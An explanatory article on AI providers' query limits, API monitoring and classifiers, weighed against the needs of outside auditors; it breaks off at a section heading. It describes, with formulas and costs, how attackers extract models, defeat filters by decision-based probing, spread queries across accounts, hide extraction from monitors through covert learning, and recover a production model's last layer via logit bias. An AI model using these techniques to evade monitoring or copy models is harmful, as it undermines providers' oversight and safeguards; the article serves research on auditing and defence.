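# Query Limits and API Monitoring: Defence Against Attacks and Obstacle to Outside Audits

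## What query limits and API monitoring are

The companies that build the strongest AI models mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access. A customer's program sends questions and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands for communicating with those servers. Because every question passes through its servers, the company that runs the model (the provider) can count the questions, read them, refuse some of them and cut the customer off. Query limits cap how much a customer may ask in a given time. In API monitoring, the provider records and checks what customers ask and what the model answers.

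Providers use query limits and API monitoring partly for security. A rival with enough answers from a model can train a cheaper imitation, and an attacker with enough attempts can find an input that gets past a safeguard. But the same controls also hinder outside testers, who ask many questions, some of them odd or unpleasant, to check models for bias, errors or dangerous abilities.

### What happens to a query

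A customer opens an account, usually in the name of an organisation, and receives a key, a long password that the customer's program attaches to every request. Each request names a model and contains the prompt, the text the model will respond to. The provider's servers look up the key, compare the account's recent use with its limits and run the prompt through automated filters. They then pass the prompt to the model and return the answer with a count of the tokens used. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) The provider can intervene at each of these steps.

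Opening an account may take more than an e-mail address. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a customer who wants certain models or features may have to show a government-issued photo ID and sometimes take a selfie, while a business supplies its legal name and a description of its activities or intended use. One person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to run many accounts under one name. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar check in *Identity verification on Claude* and says its purposes are to prevent abuse, enforce the company's policies and meet legal duties. Neither company accepts a student card or a staff badge, and the ID they do accept confirms who a person is but not why that person is using the model.

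Anthropic and OpenAI also set rate limits. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page, as of 1 December 2026, lists separate caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens for each model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page, from October 2026, lists one cap on requests and one on tokens.

| Model | Tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Start | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out |
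| Claude Fable 5.2 | Build | 10,000 | 1,500,000 in, 300,000 out |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Scale | 13,000 | 4,000,000 in, 800,000 out |
| GPT-6 Astra | Build | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Launch | 10,000 | 4,000,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Grow | 15,000 | 40,000,000 |

OpenAI moves an organisation up these tiers automatically as its credit purchases pass set thresholds. Anthropic bases the tier on usage history and account standing, and may start new customers in an Evaluation tier, with limits below the figures above, to guard against fraud and abuse. It also caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 and $200,000 in its three standard tiers. The per-minute allowance refills continuously instead of resetting each minute, so a cap of 60 requests a minute may work as one request a second. Both companies also limit how fast traffic may grow, so a sudden burst can fail even when the customer is well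 below the cap.

Security is only one reason providers limit queries. OpenAI says its limits prevent abuse, give everyone fair access, and manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is a flood of requests meant to overload the service, not an attempt to copy a model. Anthropic also cites misuse, capacity, and fair distribution, and adds that limits keep customers from overspending by accident. The published limits are therefore poor evidence of how many queries a provider considers dangerous. They also rise with a customer's spending, so a well-funded customer trying to copy a model may be allowed more queries than a doctoral student.

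The provider also decides how much of the model's output to show. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and an API can return these probabilities (usually as logarithms, hence "log probabilities") or only the text. The probabilities give both copiers and auditors more information per answer. According to an error message quoted in a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, the company's "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer, do not support log probabilities. Anthropic's customers can read a summary of a model's written reasoning, but a filter stops requests to reproduce the reasoning itself in the answer, according to the company's *Refusals and fallback*. The filter therefore hinders auditors who want to compare this reasoning with the model's stated reasons, as well as people who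 are collecting it to train another model.

Providers can also keep the prompts and answers, for periods that depend on the contract. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI blocks individual suspicious requests from organisations with a zero-data-retention arrangement, in addition to watching for patterns across the account. This is presumably because it has fewer records to go back to.

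Classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk, do most abuse detection. On Anthropic's newer models, they check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Anthropic's API reports a refusal under one of five headings: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, extraction of reasoning, and other harms. Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger every heading except extraction of reasoning. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company also looks beyond the text of a request, "factoring in a range of account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests.

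The consequences of a flag depend on the provider and the subject. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, introduced with GPT-5, the company may first withhold an answer while it runs further checks. An organisation that repeatedly reaches a high risk level gets an error and a warning e-mail, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. If the customer's product labels each of its users, OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole organisation, but it cannot currently undo such a block. The most severe step is suspending the account.

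Anthropic often reroutes requests to a weaker model instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists offensive cybersecurity, a narrow set of tasks in developing large language models, and "a large fraction" of the biology questions with both harmful and beneficial uses. In the company's apps, a model from its Opus line handles these requests. API customers get a refusal unless they have turned on rerouting. Requests to extract reasoning are never rerouted. Anthropic charges for refusals in three of its categories, including reasoning extraction, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

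Rerouting makes it harder to measure a model. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, it recorded a switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The API names the model that answered, so a careful tester will notice the switch, but the tester must still choose whether to score the model alone or the service customers actually receive.

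### Copying, attacking and auditing

Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its parameters (the numbers set during training, also called weights) or to build a working copy. For example, someone might submit thousands of invented loan applications to a bank's scoring model and fit a formula that returns the same scores.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, as when a start-up trains a small chatbot on a hundred thousand answers from a large one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls the technique widely used and legitimate, and notes that laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. Distillation counts as extraction when the provider forbids it. In the same announcement, Anthropic accused the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude in breach of its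 terms.

In a decision-based attack, the attacker instead looks for an input that defeats the model, using only the model's final decision on each query. A spammer carries out such an attack by changing a message one word at a time and resubmitting it until the filter lets it through.

An outside audit is a systematic test of a model, against criteria set beforehand, by someone independent of the provider. A university group might send a hiring model the same CV under different names and compare the scores. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish external auditors hired by the audited company from third parties it has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Third parties sometimes audit without notifying the company, which leaves them with minimal access. Some conduct "sock puppet" audits, in which programs pose as ordinary users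 and look to the provider like any other fake accounts.

### How far into the system an auditor can see

A customer who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes other kinds. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each token. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output), as well as the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). De facto white-box access lets an auditor run any of these procedures on the provider's machines, but not copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers material related to the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

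Cen and Alur arrive at black-box access as the minimum by elimination. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, the settings and the learning algorithm, and those models may differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness. An auditor who sees only the training data therefore cannot establish how the finished model behaves. The same is true of an auditor who sees only the training procedure, or only the architecture without its weights, though any of these may reveal an obvious flaw. Queries to the finished model do establish how it behaves, and nobody can attribute the evidence to some other model. Black-box access is the minimum because it is the weakest form of access to the finished model.

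Testing through queries also has practical advantages. The provider does not have to reveal its trade secrets, the auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen, and the same test still works after the developer changes the architecture. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car, and compare having the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. They do not think query testing is always enough, because it cannot show what the developers intended, which matters in much of US law. They also expect auditors often to need log probabilities or other information.

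Casper and colleagues are more concerned with what queries cannot establish. A model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor has to choose a few by rule of thumb, and the usual choices miss some failures, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. This is a real handicap on a commercial API, although Anthropic removes part of it by labelling refusals that come from its classifiers.

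One of their examples is sycophancy, where a model panders to the user's opinions. An auditor who suspects that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently can send it questions from both and compare the replies. If the replies match, the auditor has learned only about those questions. With white-box access, the auditor could check whether the model's internal activations reveal the user's politics. If they don't, that would be much stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

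The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since neither treats queries as useless or as sufficient for everything. Whether queries are enough depends largely on what an audit has to prove. One bad answer shows that a fault exists, but Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of good answers can guarantee its absence without further assumptions. Queries may well be enough to show that a hiring model discriminates, but they are a weak basis for certifying that a model could never help someone build a weapon.

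The form of access also affects how many queries an auditor needs. Several black-box attack methods estimate gradients from the answers to many queries, whereas an auditor with white-box access could compute them directly. Confining auditors to the API therefore increases the traffic that rate limits restrict. Providers still have a reason to do so, since stronger access, according to Cen and Alur, brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch. Casper and colleagues accept that this risk exists but think it can be managed through restricted research APIs, secure rooms on the provider's premises, and confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. They add that withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, because a small subset of weights reveals little, and certain products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct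 the parameters.

Cen and Alur's minimum is black-box access, which they define as the ability to query the model on inputs of the auditor's choice. An ordinary API account can fall short even of that if a classifier blocks queries on whole subjects.

### The same 50,000 questions

Suppose a competitor and an auditor each send a model the same 50,000 test questions on medicine, law and programming. The competitor wants to use the answers as training material, while the auditor wants to count how many are wrong.

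Per-minute limits barely slow either of them. If each question runs to 200 tokens and each answer to 500, the job comes to 10 million input tokens and 25 million output tokens. In Anthropic's lowest standard tier, the cap on output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 is the tightest limit, and under it the job takes a little over four hours. A customer who can wait for the answers could submit all the questions in one batch, which holds up to 100,000 requests. At OpenAI's standard prices for GPT-6 Astra, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the job costs $1,350, or half that as a batch. Cost may matter more than time, because a bill of $1,350 would exceed the monthly spending cap in Anthropic's two lower tiers.

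In both cases the provider sees an account, a payment and 50,000 questions. The difference arises later, outside the provider's systems, when the competitor trains a model and the auditor publishes a table of errors. An identity check would help if both customers were candid, but the competitor has an obvious motive to hide behind a front company, and the auditor may not want to announce a test the provider could then prepare for. A classifier that reads the questions cannot tell the customers apart, because the questions are identical. Any threshold for volume, pace or subject will let both through or stop both, unless the provider knows something about them that is not in the traffic.

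## How many queries attackers and auditors need in theory

The figure of 50,000 questions in that example was arbitrary. The number a copier or an auditor needs depends on how much each answer reveals and, for the auditor, on how rare the fault is. In simple cases, a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate it.

### Copying a simple model

A bank's scoring model might multiply each of d inputs (income, age, debts and so on) by a weight, add a constant, and convert the total into a probability of repayment. The copier has d + 1 unknowns to find, the d weights and the constant. If the API returns the exact probability, the copier can reverse the conversion to recover the total, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknowns. A set of d + 1 independent equations has exactly one solution, while a smaller set has infinitely many, so d + 1 queries are both necessary and sufficient.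 Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copier can send all the queries in one batch, and the number needed does not depend on how much training data the bank used.

Now suppose the API returns only "approve" or "refuse". The copier takes one application the bank approves and one it refuses, and asks about the point halfway between them. The answer shows which half of the interval contains the boundary between approval and refusal. Repeating this 20 times shrinks the interval by a factor of 2^20, which locates a boundary point to about one part in a million. For a model with d inputs, d such points generally determine the whole boundary, so copying a model with 40 inputs takes about 800 queries instead of 41. The copy makes the same decisions as the original but not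 the same probability estimates, because doubling every weight and the constant changes the probabilities without changing any decision.

Hiding the scores therefore means that copying a model takes more queries, but it doesn't prevent copying. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) takes from learning theory the general result that the number of yes/no queries needed grows in proportion to d log(1/ε), where ε is the error the copier will tolerate. The paper also proves that if a provider falsifies some answers at random, this number is multiplied only by a logarithmic factor. For more complicated models, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries without scores as with them.

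An attacker can defeat a filter without making a full copy of it. Binary search finds one point where the filter's decision flips, and a decision-based attack then moves along the boundary towards an input that still does what the attacker wants. In experiments, the second stage uses most of the queries.

Richer answers reduce the number of queries needed, whereas hiding scores increases it. Some services offer counterfactual explanations, such as the smallest change that would have turned a refusal into an approval. For a linear model, one such explanation can reveal the whole decision boundary, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). If "smallest" means the shortest straight line, that line meets the flat boundary at a right angle, so its direction gives the relative weights and its end gives the boundary's position.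 *Bits Leaked per Query*, by Kaneko and Baldwin, generalizes the trade-off for language models, finding that the number of queries an attacker needs grows roughly as log(1/ε) divided by the bits of relevant information in each answer.

*OML* (2024), a proposal for letting people run a model while its owner keeps control, includes a formula for capping queries. The number of permitted answers must stay below a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d now measures the model's complexity and δ is a tolerated probability of failure. But the formula assumes that questions are drawn at random. With d = 40 and an error ε of 1 percent, it allows on the order of 400,000 answers, whereas a copier who chooses each question by halving needs about 280. Even with some leeway for the unspecified constant, this cap would be far too generous.

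### Finding a fault

For an auditor, the number of queries depends mainly on how rare the fault is. Suppose a model answers a fraction p of some class of questions badly, and the auditor draws n questions from that class at random. The chance that every answer is good is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad answer, that figure must fall to 5 percent, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

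The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. A fault that appears once in 100 answers takes 299 queries, one that appears once in 1,000 takes 2,995, and one that appears once in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

By the same formula, an auditor who gets n good answers and no bad ones can say with 95 percent confidence only that the fault rate is below about 3/n. After 50,000 good answers, the rate could still be as high as about six faults per 100,000 answers, or 60 a day on a service that handles a million such questions daily. The rate could also be zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower limit of the standard confidence interval stays at zero until a harmful answer appears.

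Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a harder test. It asks how well a clean result distinguishes a model with fault rate p from one with half that rate, rather than whether a fault of frequency p would have appeared. The number of queries, n, must reach about 4.6/p for a clean result to shift the odds tenfold towards the safer model. That is 458 queries for a fault rate of one in 100, and about 460,000 for one in 100,000.

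These counts assume independent trials, which are hard to arrange with language models. A hundred paraphrases of one question may all succeed or fail together, and the auditor then learns little more than from a single question. The auditor also has to decide whether p is the fraction of prompts that trigger a fault or the fraction of randomly sampled answers to a given prompt that contain it. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers the second case, and gives the example of an unsafe answer with a probability of one in a million. Ten answers per prompt will almost never reveal it, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it would take about three million.

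Skilled testing can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that succeeds 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers from a fixed list of prompts whose harm rate is one in 1,000. This depends on the gap between the two success rates, so the failure of a jailbreak that works equally well on both kinds of model is no evidence that a model is safe. Each campaign may also contain many queries, and an auditor who adapts each prompt to the last reply will look more like an attacker than one who works through a list.

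Bias audits need a different calculation, because the auditor is comparing two rates instead of waiting for one event. Suppose a hiring model rejects 10 percent of one group and 12 percent of another. The auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (this chance is the test's power) and accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference where there is none. The usual formula gives, for each group,

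n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800.

The two groups together take about 7,700 queries. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, small gaps take many more queries to detect. Telling 10 percent from 11 percent takes about 14,700 per group, while telling 10 percent from 20 percent takes only about 200. The auditor can use far fewer queries by sending the same CV under two names, which cancels out differences between candidates. If 3 percent of CVs fail only under the second name and 1 percent only under the first, about 780 pairs are enough.

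An honest audit leaks some information about the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) gives an example in which the auditor knows at the start that the model is one of 1,000 candidates, and the answers narrow these to 20, removing about 5.64 bits of uncertainty. The paper also proves that finding a small set of its cross-group queries that would identify the model is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. This gives a provider some reassurance, though a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy for a particular model.

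### How long a rate limit delays them

If a job takes Q queries, and the provider allows r queries a minute on each of k accounts, the job takes

T = Q / (r k) minutes.

The table applies the formula at 50 queries a minute.

| Job | Queries | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a 40-input linear model from exact scores | 41 | 49 seconds | half a second |
| Copy its decisions from yes/no answers | 800 | 16 minutes | 10 seconds |
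| Compare rejection rates of 10% and 12% | 7,700 | 2.6 hours | 1.5 minutes |
| See a one-in-100,000 fault | 300,000 | 100 hours | 1 hour |
| See a one-in-a-million fault | 3,000,000 | 6 weeks | 10 hours |

Fifty queries a minute is low by current standards. At 500 tokens an answer, the output cap in Anthropic's Start tier allows 200 answers a minute from Claude Fable 5.2, so the 300,000 queries take 25 hours. At the OpenAI prices used above, they cost $8,100. Splitting the queries across more accounts reduces the time but not the total cost.

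A small copying job finishes quickly even on one account. In a large job, the attacker can choose the number of accounts, k, but the auditor usually cannot. An auditor who has identified themselves to the provider and plans to publish under that name has one account or a few. Opening a hundred more under invented names could breach the provider's terms and would give the provider an easy reason to dismiss the findings. An attacker has no reputation to protect and will add accounts as long as each one costs less than the value of the time it saves. A low rate limit can therefore delay an honest auditor by four days and an attacker by an hour.

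A cap on total use widens the gap. If each account is limited to 10,000 queries a month, the auditor with one account needs two and a half years to make those 300,000 queries, while an attacker with 30 accounts needs a month.

Identity checks change this when they make a large k expensive. The limit must apply to a verified person or organisation rather than an e-mail address, and a false identity must cost more than the attacker will pay. If each usable identity cost $200, a hundred of them would add $20,000 to the $8,100 bill, and the attacker might prefer to wait. If nobody could obtain a second identity, attacker and auditor would both have to wait 100 hours. The checks are much less effective if they cover only some models, or if a reseller passes on many customers' requests under one genuine name. They also don't shorten the auditor's wait unless the provider raises r for people it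 has verified.

### What the queries alone can reveal

A provider that cannot rely on users' identities can still examine their queries. For some models, however, cryptographers have shown that even a complete record of queries and answers may not be enough to identify a user who is copying the model.

*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) begins with a biologist who must run experiments in full view of rivals but wants to be the only one who learns anything from them. A covert learning algorithm has to meet two conditions. First, the learner must, with high probability, end up with a nearly optimal model of the function under study. Second, there must be a program, called a simulator, that is given only random examples of the function and produces a fake record of questions and answers that no efficient program can tell from the real one. An eavesdropper who reads the whole exchange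 therefore learns nothing more than they could have learned from some random examples.

The constructions rest on a puzzle called learning parity with noise (LPN), in which the solver must find a secret subset of positions in a string of bits. For each of many random strings, the solver learns whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but some of the answers are wrong. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can find the subset despite these errors, though simple algebra would reveal it if every answer were correct. In Canetti and Karchmer's constructions, the learner masks each query by adding an instance of the puzzle to it. The query then looks random to anyone who lacks the secret, which the learner uses to interpret the response. They prove that this works for noisy parity functions and for decision trees of moderate size, which classify an input through a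 series of branching tests. The result for trees needs a stronger assumption, that LPN resists even attacks that take nearly exponential time.

This theory does not apply to the bank's linear model. Covert learning is relevant only when random examples are not enough to learn the function, and a copier who sees exact scores can recover a linear model from d + 1 random queries. This should not reassure the bank, because a copier using random queries has no special pattern to hide.

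In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) uses covert learning to prove a limit on monitoring. An observational defence tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a customer's queries. Karchmer calls a defence complete if benign customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors before they succeed. Under the same strong LPN assumption, no efficient observational defence for models computable by moderate-sized decision trees can be sound if it meets a basic form of completeness.

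The theorem leaves the provider several defences. It does not cover identity checks or payment records, because they are not queries. It also does not cover a provider willing to turn away legitimate customers. A masked query to a decision tree looks like a random string of bits, and a hospital whose customers send only plausible patient records could reject such strings. Karchmer extends the technique to some less uniform inputs, but for those inputs the proof covers only functions that depend on very few input variables.

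Several observers are harder to evade than one only if they share what they see. In *Locally Covert Learning*, Holmgren and Jawale (2023) study a learner who divides the queries among k servers and hides the function from any k − 1 of them acting together. The result applies to another restricted class of functions, but it is relevant to any model hosted by several cloud companies that keep separate logs.

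Stateful detection uses a different clue: an attacker who probes one input tends to send many near-copies of it. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse how many such queries a detector can catch at a given false positive rate. In their toy model the detector rounds each coordinate of an input to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if two queries round to the same values. The attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to each coordinate. With a single coordinate, the detection rate is at most

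1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − false positive rate),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first bracket is the chance that the noise exceeds half a unit. At β = 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector catches at most 69 percent of attack queries. At β = 1 it catches at most 39 percent, and accepting false alarms on a fifth of legitimate traffic raises that only to 51 percent.

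For d coordinates, Hooda and colleagues raise the first bracket to the power d, which gives the probability that every coordinate moves by more than half a unit. In their model, however, one such move is enough to escape detection. Their bound is therefore valid but much too loose. With 100 coordinates and β = 0.25, it caps the detection rate at almost 100 percent, whereas the correct calculation caps it at about 2 percent.

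Their second theorem covers any detector whose measure of similarity roughly follows the distance between inputs. Detection and false alarms again rise together, but the theorem rules out good detection only when the attacker's noise is about as large as the typical distance between unrelated inputs, and few attacks need that much. Their tests on two image detectors are more informative. Across all the thresholds they tried, catching more attacks meant more false alarms, and noisier queries made this tradeoff worse. The noise also hinders the attacker, since it gives a poorer estimate of which way to move the input.

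### From small classifiers to language models

The auditor's formulas apply to language models almost unchanged. They require random sampling, independent trials and a fixed rule for what counts as a fault, but do not depend on how the model works internally.

Nobody can solve for a language model's weights with d + 1 linear equations, so the copying formulas do not carry over directly, but theorists have found efficient methods for simplified language models. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, show how to copy a model whose output distribution has a simple enough structure, by choosing how texts begin and observing how the model continues them. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) covers a model whose internal state follows a linear rule that changes with each token. Someone who can ask for its logits (the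 raw scores behind the token probabilities) after any text can copy it with a number of queries polynomial in the size of the state, the vocabulary, the length of the text and 1/ε. Someone who sees only samples of its text faces, in the worst case, the same noisy-parity problem that covert learning relies on. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) extends the guarantee to models that have this structure only approximately, and presents them as a reasonable approximation of modern language models.

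A polynomial number of queries is still impractical here. Multiplying a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens by a text length of 1,000 tokens already gives 100 million. The attacker also needs logits, which an API may withhold. But a rival seldom needs a faithful copy. Distillation succeeds if the student model becomes good at the tasks the rival cares about, and none of these theorems sets a minimum number of queries for that.

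The results on monitoring apply only partly to chatbots. Canetti and Karchmer's masks produce random bit strings, and a chatbot's provider could easily spot random strings of tokens. Hooda and colleagues assume continuous inputs with Gaussian noise, but text changes a word at a time, and changing one word can reverse the meaning.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) analyses the problem more directly, for campaigns spread over many accounts. Suppose a group of ordinary customers whose queries follow the same statistical pattern as the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in a fraction α of weeks. Then no test can catch the campaign in more than α/π of the weeks in which it runs. If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider accepts one false alarm in a hundred weeks, the limit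 is 10 percent. The proof needs no cryptography. It assumes that such a group exists, and an audit team running a benchmark from ten accounts could be one. In Khilar's experiments, benchmark runs set off one monitor about as often as distillation did.

But if the two patterns differ at all, the provider's chance of detecting the campaign grows over time. Khilar shows that the number of weeks needed to detect a campaign is about ln(1/α) divided by a measure of how much its traffic differs from ordinary traffic. Whoever runs the campaign can reduce that difference only by asking fewer of the questions they want answered. In Khilar's worked example, a group of accounts sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, and ordinary users devote 1.48 percent of their queries to the useful subject. The attacker can therefore send about 290 useful queries that look normal. Against an ideal monitor that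 already knows which accounts to watch, the attacker can add only about 51 more before the evidence is strong enough to raise an alarm. A real monitor has to find the accounts first, and an attacker who forwards genuine customers' requests may escape the limit altogether.

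## Experiments on the query cost of attacks

Tramèr and colleagues tested their copying methods on commercial services run by Amazon and BigML, which in 2016 trained models on customers' data and answered queries to those models over the internet. The team trained models in its own accounts as targets, then copied them through the query interface alone. On Amazon's service, copying a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying one trained on census records took 1,485 queries. On BigML's service, copying two decision trees took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every test input.

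Decision trees needed a different method because a tree's confidence score jumps between fixed values, so the attacker has no equations to solve. But the end points of a tree often have different scores, so a score can identify the path an input took. The attacker changes one feature of the input at a time, and a change in the score reveals one of the tree's branching tests.

These attacks cost very little. Google's minimum price at the time was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so copying one of the simple linear models would have cost less than ten cents. BigML charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000, so copying the larger tree would have cost $20 or less. A customer who needed many predictions could save money by copying the model first.

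The number of queries needed rises with the size of the model. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries, five per parameter, before the copy agreed with the original more than 99.9 percent of the time. At that ratio, a language model with 7 billion parameters would take 35 billion queries, and nobody has shown that the method works near that size.

### One layer of a language model

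Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, set themselves a smaller target, the last layer of the model. A language model first turns a prompt into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The last layer then converts this list into a logit, or raw score, for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. If g(p) is the list for prompt p, and W is the layer's table of weights with l rows and h columns, the scores are

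z = W g(p).

A language model's vocabulary is much larger than its width. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of the open LLaMA models ranged from 4,096 to 8,192. The scores therefore cannot all vary independently. In a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five, each answer consists of five scores, but all five depend on the same two numbers. Once an attacker has two independent answers, every further answer is a weighted sum of those two. The number of independent answers, known as the rank, reveals the width.

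In practice, the attacker sends somewhat more than h random prompts, where h is the model's width, and puts the answers side by side in a table. Rounding errors make every answer look slightly independent of the others, so the attacker computes the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. The same calculation recovers the weights W, but with their columns mixed by an unknown h-by-h matrix.

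No commercial API returned all the scores, but some returned enough to reconstruct them. OpenAI's showed log probabilities for the five likeliest tokens. It also had a feature called logit bias, which let customers add a number to the scores of chosen tokens in order to encourage or forbid certain words. An attacker could add a large bias B to four tokens, lifting them into the top five beside the model's own favourite, R. If y stands for the log probabilities that the API returns, the score of each lifted token i relative to R is

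z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

Each query thus reveals four scores. Getting the scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt, but an attacker who only wants the width, h, can stop after slightly more than h tokens.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models. Finding the width of ada, one of the smallest, took fewer than 2 million queries and cost about $1, and recovering its whole last layer cost $4. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, finding the width took fewer than 40 million queries each and cost $200 for one and $800 for the other. The team did not extract their whole last layers, which it estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000 respectively. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish those of gpt-3.5-turbo.

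Millions of queries cost so little because OpenAI charged by the token and each query contained only a few. A cap on requests would therefore slow this attack much more than a cap on tokens would. The lowest GPT-6 Astra limit in the table of current limits is 5,000 requests a minute. At that rate, 2 million queries would take less than seven hours, but the 400 million that the team allowed for the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would take almost eight weeks.

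The attacker gains little from this attack. The width is a trade secret and a clue to the model's size, but the last layer is a small part of the model, and the team saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same leak. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096 for under $1,000. Their measurement showed only that the width was at most about 4,650, but corrupted answers can make a model look wider than it is, and model widths are often powers of two, so they chose the nearest one.

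### What the repairs cost researchers

OpenAI had already restricted access to log probabilities in 2023. Until then, a customer could submit a text and get the log probability of every token in it. Afterwards the API returned log probabilities only for tokens that the model generated, so researchers could no longer directly measure the probability the model assigned to a passage of their own.

Carlini's team warned the affected companies about the new attack in December 2023. According to the team's blog post, which has the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combine logit bias and log probabilities. These limits make the attack about ten times as expensive but do not prevent it, because an attacker can still adjust the biases and see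 which token ranks first. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

The restriction also raised the price of some methods for outside auditors. Finlayson and colleagues had shown that the set of scores a model can produce works as a signature. If the scores change but the signature does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model, while a new signature points to full retraining. An auditor could use this to detect unannounced updates, or to catch a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence. Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated the signature on open models, where they could check the result. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that obtaining it would cost $512 with log probabilities and $16,384 without them, using the best previously published method.

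Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should keep the API features that reveal a model's width, because knowing the width does not help a competitor build a better model, whereas customers who can check for updates have a reason to trust the provider. This argument is persuasive for the width but weaker for the full scores, which also help people who distil models, though they replied that this threat already existed. Carlini and colleagues focused on defences, but they also noted that removing logit bias altogether would hurt researchers who use it to constrain a model's output or imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

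Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes a monitoring method that needs only log probabilities. It sends very short prompts, requests one token at a time and checks for shifts in the log probabilities. The method is cheap and very sensitive, and the 2024 restriction does not prevent it. But it cannot work on OpenAI's reasoning models, which do not return log probabilities.

Log probabilities alone can still leak technical details. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues use 20 log probabilities from a single request to identify the number format in which a model computes its scores. Rate limits cannot prevent this attack because it takes only one query. Converting scores to log probabilities shifts them all by the same amount, so the method searches for a shift that turns them back into values a given format can represent. The results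 indicated that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o a 16-bit one.

### Training a rival on the answers

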